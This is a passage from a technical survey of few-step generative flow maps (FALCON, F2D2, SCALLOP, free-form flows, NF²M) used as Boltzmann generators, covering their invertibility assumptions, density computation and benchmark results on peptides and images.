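*Riemannian MeanFlow* (2026), which extends the method to curved spaces, assumes local invertibility in its proof that the optimal network recovers the flow. In its experiments, jumping forward and then back could return points close to where they started, even without a loss term to enforce this. *BiFM* (2026) trains forward and backward average velocities together so that users can encode photographs in a few steps for editing.

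### FALCON's round-trip penalty

FALCON, the method of Rehman and colleagues, adds such a term to make few-step maps usable as Boltzmann generators. The penalty is the average of

‖x − X(X(x, s, t), t, s)‖²

over training points x at time s and random times s and t. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a noise point, a data point and the two times, and compute the position and velocity on the straight path at time s.
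2. Compute the MeanFlow loss. (The paper's formula has a minus sign before (t − s) du/ds, but the definition of u requires a plus.)
3. Jump from s to t, then use the same network to jump back from t to s.
4. Add λ times the squared round-trip error to the loss and update the network.

To get the density of a sample, FALCON computes the full Jacobian of every jump and subtracts the logarithm of its absolute determinant from the log-density. This takes about d network evaluations per jump, where d is the number of coordinates. The d³ operations for the determinant are negligible for these molecules. Alanine dipeptide, a small test molecule, has 66 coordinates, so four jumps take about 264 evaluations. A solver that calls the network 257 times and computes the exact trace each time needs about 17,000. For a CIFAR-10 image, one jump would take 3,072 evaluations. *A Long-Short Flow-Map Perspective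 for Drifting Models* (2026) notes that computing the determinant of a learned jump does not scale to high-dimensional data.

Rehman and colleagues trained networks with 3.2 million parameters on simulations of four short protein fragments. The training data came from the early part of each simulation and underrepresented some molecular shapes, so the importance weights had to correct real errors. The table compares FALCON with an adaptive solver by effective sample size, as a fraction of the 10,000 samples drawn.

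| Molecule | Jumps | Effective sample size with jumps | Network calls by the solver | Effective sample size with the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine dipeptide | 4 | 0.067 | 257 | 0.264 |
| Tri-alanine | 8 | 0.077 | 265 | 0.125 |
| Alanine tetrapeptide | 8 | 0.055 | 200 | 0.129 |
| Hexa-alanine | 16 | 0.060 | 207 | 0.128 |

On alanine dipeptide, 10,000 samples from FALCON are equivalent to about 670 equally weighted ones, compared with 2,640 for the solver. But FALCON makes far fewer network calls, so it yields about 16 times as many effective samples per call. It also did better than SBG, a normalizing flow with invertible layers, which had an effective sample size of 0.030 on the same molecule, or about 300 per 10,000 samples. Even with five million samples, SBG matched the reference energies less well than FALCON.

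Rehman and colleagues tried penalty weights λ from 1 to 100,000 on alanine dipeptide and settled on 10. Weak penalties left the map hard to invert and lowered performance, while strong ones made it invertible but worsened the samples. Strong penalties may worsen the samples partly because they favour maps that barely transform the noise, since the penalty is exactly zero when u = 0, which leaves every point where it is.

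### Testing FALCON's guarantee

Rehman and colleagues prove that if the round-trip loss is exactly zero, the map is invertible and the change-of-variables formula holds, because the backward jump then undoes the forward jump. But the trained network does not reach zero loss, and its backward jumps returned points to their starting positions with an error of around 0.01.

The researchers then tested whether the forward map or the backward map caused the error. They froze the forward map, generated 200,000 pairs of noise points and outputs, and trained a second network to recover the noise from the outputs. On fresh noise, this network's error was near 10⁻⁴, similar to that of normalizing flows with invertible layers. This is good evidence that most of the 0.01 error came from an inaccurate backward map rather than collisions, because no network can recover which noise point produced an output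 that several share.

This test averages over samples, so it can miss rare collisions, although Rehman and colleagues call it a proof that an inverse exists. Suppose the map sends some pairs of noise points, each pair 0.2 apart, to the same output. The best possible inverse returns the midpoint, which is off by 0.1 for each point. Such pairs could make up 1 percent of the noise if 10⁻⁴ is a mean squared error, or one millionth if it is a root mean square.

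The test can miss small folds even if they are everywhere, because a round-trip error of at most e rules out only collisions between points more than 2e apart. For example, if the jump is x + 0.01 sin(1000x) and the inverse returns its input unchanged, the error never exceeds 0.01, although the jump folds along the whole line. Replacing the sine term with 0.0001 sin(100,000x) gives the same range of slopes but an error of at most 10⁻⁴. The computed density would then be wrong almost everywhere, by factors that can reach 11 or more.

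Draxler, Sorrenson and colleagues (2024) discuss the same possibility for their own model in *Free-form Flows*. They note that such a map needs a very large second derivative, which ordinary training tends to discourage, and report that they do not see it in practice. Fine wrinkles are therefore unlikely, but still worth checking for.

FALCON already computes every determinant but discards the sign. A program should record the signs, which takes almost no extra computation, because a smooth jump with a positive determinant at one sample and a negative one at another is not one-to-one. The full Jacobian matrix also gives the smallest singular value at each sample. Matching signs don't prove invertibility, and proving it requires one of the global criteria from earlier sections.

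Suppose the map folds so that n noise points land on the same arrangement y, and the i-th contributes aᵢ to the output density there. Samples arrive at y from the i-th point at a rate proportional to aᵢ, and FALCON gives each of them the weight exp(−U(y))/aᵢ. Each point therefore adds the same total weight, proportional to exp(−U(y)), so y receives n times the weight it should, however unequal the aᵢ are.

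A fold typically produces three preimages. If it covers a region that holds 10 percent of the Boltzmann distribution, the weighted samples put the region's probability at

0.3/(0.9 + 0.3) = 25 percent.

The free-energy difference between this region and the rest is then off by ln 3 ≈ 1.1 in units of thermal energy. The effective sample size may not reveal this error, because it measures how much the weights vary, not whether they are correct.

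Rehman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot efficiently guarantee correct likelihoods, but say the likelihoods are accurate enough for reweighting in practice. After reweighting, FALCON's energy distribution on alanine dipeptide differed from the reference simulation by 0.225, compared with 0.442 for the solver. The weights also restored a molecular shape that was too rare in the training data. A large fold would probably have spoiled this agreement. But a fold over a region with 0.1 percent of the probability would raise its share to only 0.3 percent, a change that could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of energy distributions.

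### Learning the density change along with the jump

F2D2, the method of Ai and colleagues, avoids the determinant by giving the network a second output, D(x, s, t), which predicts the average of −div v along the trajectory. Each jump then updates the log-density by simple addition:

log pₜ = log pₛ + (t − s) D(x, s, t).

For jumps of length zero, training compares D with a random estimate of −div v. For longer jumps, it applies the same kind of consistency condition to D as to u.

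F2D2 assumes invertibility. D approximates the density change of the exact flow, while the samples come from the approximate jumps. If the jumps sent all noise points to one image, D could still return plausible values, because its formula never uses the Jacobian matrix of X. The method also has no exact way to map a real image back to noise. Most few-step networks are trained only on forward jumps, so Ai and colleagues approximate a backward jump by taking the forward jump from the same point and reversing its direction. At an image, this requires a forward jump past time 1, which the network never made in training.

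On CIFAR-10, the ordinary flow matching model that served as the teacher scored 3.12 bits per dimension with 1,024 steps. With eight steps, it scored −9.93, which is impossible for pixel data. A shortcut version of F2D2 scored 3.12 with eight steps, 2.87 with four, 2.38 with two and 1.62 with one. The goal is to match the teacher's 1,024-step score, so the lower scores are errors. The four-step error of 0.25 bits per dimension, over 3,072 dimensions, changes the density by a factor of 2⁷⁶⁸.

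SCALLOP, the scalable likelihood flow map that OuYang and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the second output but replaces the random estimate in training. For a straight path from x₀ to x₁, the target for D at time t is

d/(1 − t) − x₀ · (v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀))/(1 − t).

If v is the exact marginal velocity, the average of this target over all paths through a point is −div v. Computing the target requires no derivatives of the network. With a single data point, v equals x₁ − x₀ on every path, so the second term vanishes and the target is d/(1 − t). This is correct because v contracts every direction at rate 1/(1 − t). In practice the network predicts each coordinate's contribution to the divergence separately and sums them.

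On 64 × 64 photographs of faces, F2D2 and SCALLOP both matched the teacher's average of 1.75 bits per dimension with four steps. But on individual images, F2D2 was off by an average of 0.24 bits per dimension and SCALLOP by 0.12, which is still about 1,500 bits per image.

OuYang and colleagues also tested the models as Boltzmann generators, but took FALCON's results from the FALCON paper. The energy error is the distance between the reweighted energies and those of the reference simulation, so lower is better.

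| Molecule | Effective sample size: FALCON | F2D2 | SCALLOP | Energy error: FALCON | F2D2 | SCALLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine dipeptide | 0.067 | 0.066 | 0.088 | 0.225 | 0.958 | 0.555 |
| Tri-alanine | 0.077 | 0.079 | 0.088 | 0.544 | 2.155 | 1.596 |
| Alanine tetrapeptide | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.686 | 4.209 | 1.545 |
| Hexa-alanine | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.042 | 0.892 | 10.140 | 5.845 |

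SCALLOP had a higher effective sample size than FALCON on three of the four molecules but a larger energy error on all of them. The effective sample size can be misleading when the density is learned. If the network returned −U(x) plus a constant as its log-density, all weights would be equal and the effective sample size would be at its maximum of 1, but the weights would correct nothing. OuYang and colleagues attribute the energy errors mostly to small local distortions that a short relaxation of each molecule can repair. They also bound the error in the learned density, but the bounds do not cover errors from the jumps.

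### Free-form flows

Draxler and colleagues train one unrestricted network, f, to map data to noise and another, g, to map noise back to data, without using a velocity field. Training combines maximum likelihood with the reconstruction error ‖x − g(f(x))‖².

Training with the likelihood term requires the gradient of log |det J| with respect to the network's parameters θ, where J is the Jacobian matrix of f. By Jacobi's formula, this gradient is the trace of (∂J/∂θ)J⁻¹. If g is the inverse of f, its Jacobian matrix is J⁻¹, so the program can use g to estimate the trace with one random probe and two matrix–vector products. Computing the likelihood itself after training still requires the full Jacobian matrix of g and its determinant.

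The reconstruction error encourages invertibility, as FALCON's penalty does. The main theorem assumes that f is globally invertible and that the data density is positive everywhere. Under these assumptions, every critical point of the loss with the exact inverse gives g = f⁻¹ and the correct data distribution. The theorem does not show that training produces an invertible f. Draxler and colleagues note that two networks that both output zero can be a critical point of the loss they use in practice, and they recommend a reconstruction weight large enough to exclude such solutions.

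On a system of 55 interacting particles, a free-form flow had a negative log-likelihood of −88.72, slightly worse than the −89.27 of the best flow matching model, but it generated a sample in 2.1 milliseconds instead of 40. On small organic molecules, only 8.7 percent of its samples had the right number of bonds at every atom, compared with 82.0 percent for a diffusion model. Because it sampled so quickly, it still produced a valid molecule every 8.1 milliseconds, while the diffusion model took about two seconds.

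### A comparison under equal training time

In *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows*, Grenioux, OuYang and Wu (2026) trained FALCON, F2D2 and SCALLOP from the same teacher for each molecule and matched their total training times. For most tests, they drew a million samples, selected 10,000 according to the weights and refined these with a short simulation.

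On hexa-alanine, FALCON had the lowest energy error but needed at least 991 minutes, while F2D2 took about 7. On chignolin, a miniature protein, drawing a million samples from FALCON would have taken about 500 GPU-hours, so the researchers drew only 100,000. They point out that FALCON's jumps are not guaranteed to be invertible, so its determinants may not give the exact density. In all three methods, any error in the density directly affects the weights, and drawing more samples does not remove it.

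Their own method, NF²M, starts from a noisy molecule and removes the noise in several stages. At each stage, a normalizing flow whose layers are invertible by construction proposes clean molecules, and its exact density is used to compute the weights for choosing the next, less noisy state. Only the proposals come from invertible maps. The sampler draws new random numbers at every stage, so it does not assign a unique noise point to each molecule. On chignolin, NF²M had an energy error of 4.33, compared with 4.81 for FALCON and 4.77 for SCALLOP, but these differences are within the variation between training runs. Its advantage was clearer on the distribution of bond rotations, where its error was 2.60, compared with 2.99 for FALCON and 3.57 for SCALLOP. It took 47 minutes, compared with 73 for SCALLOP.
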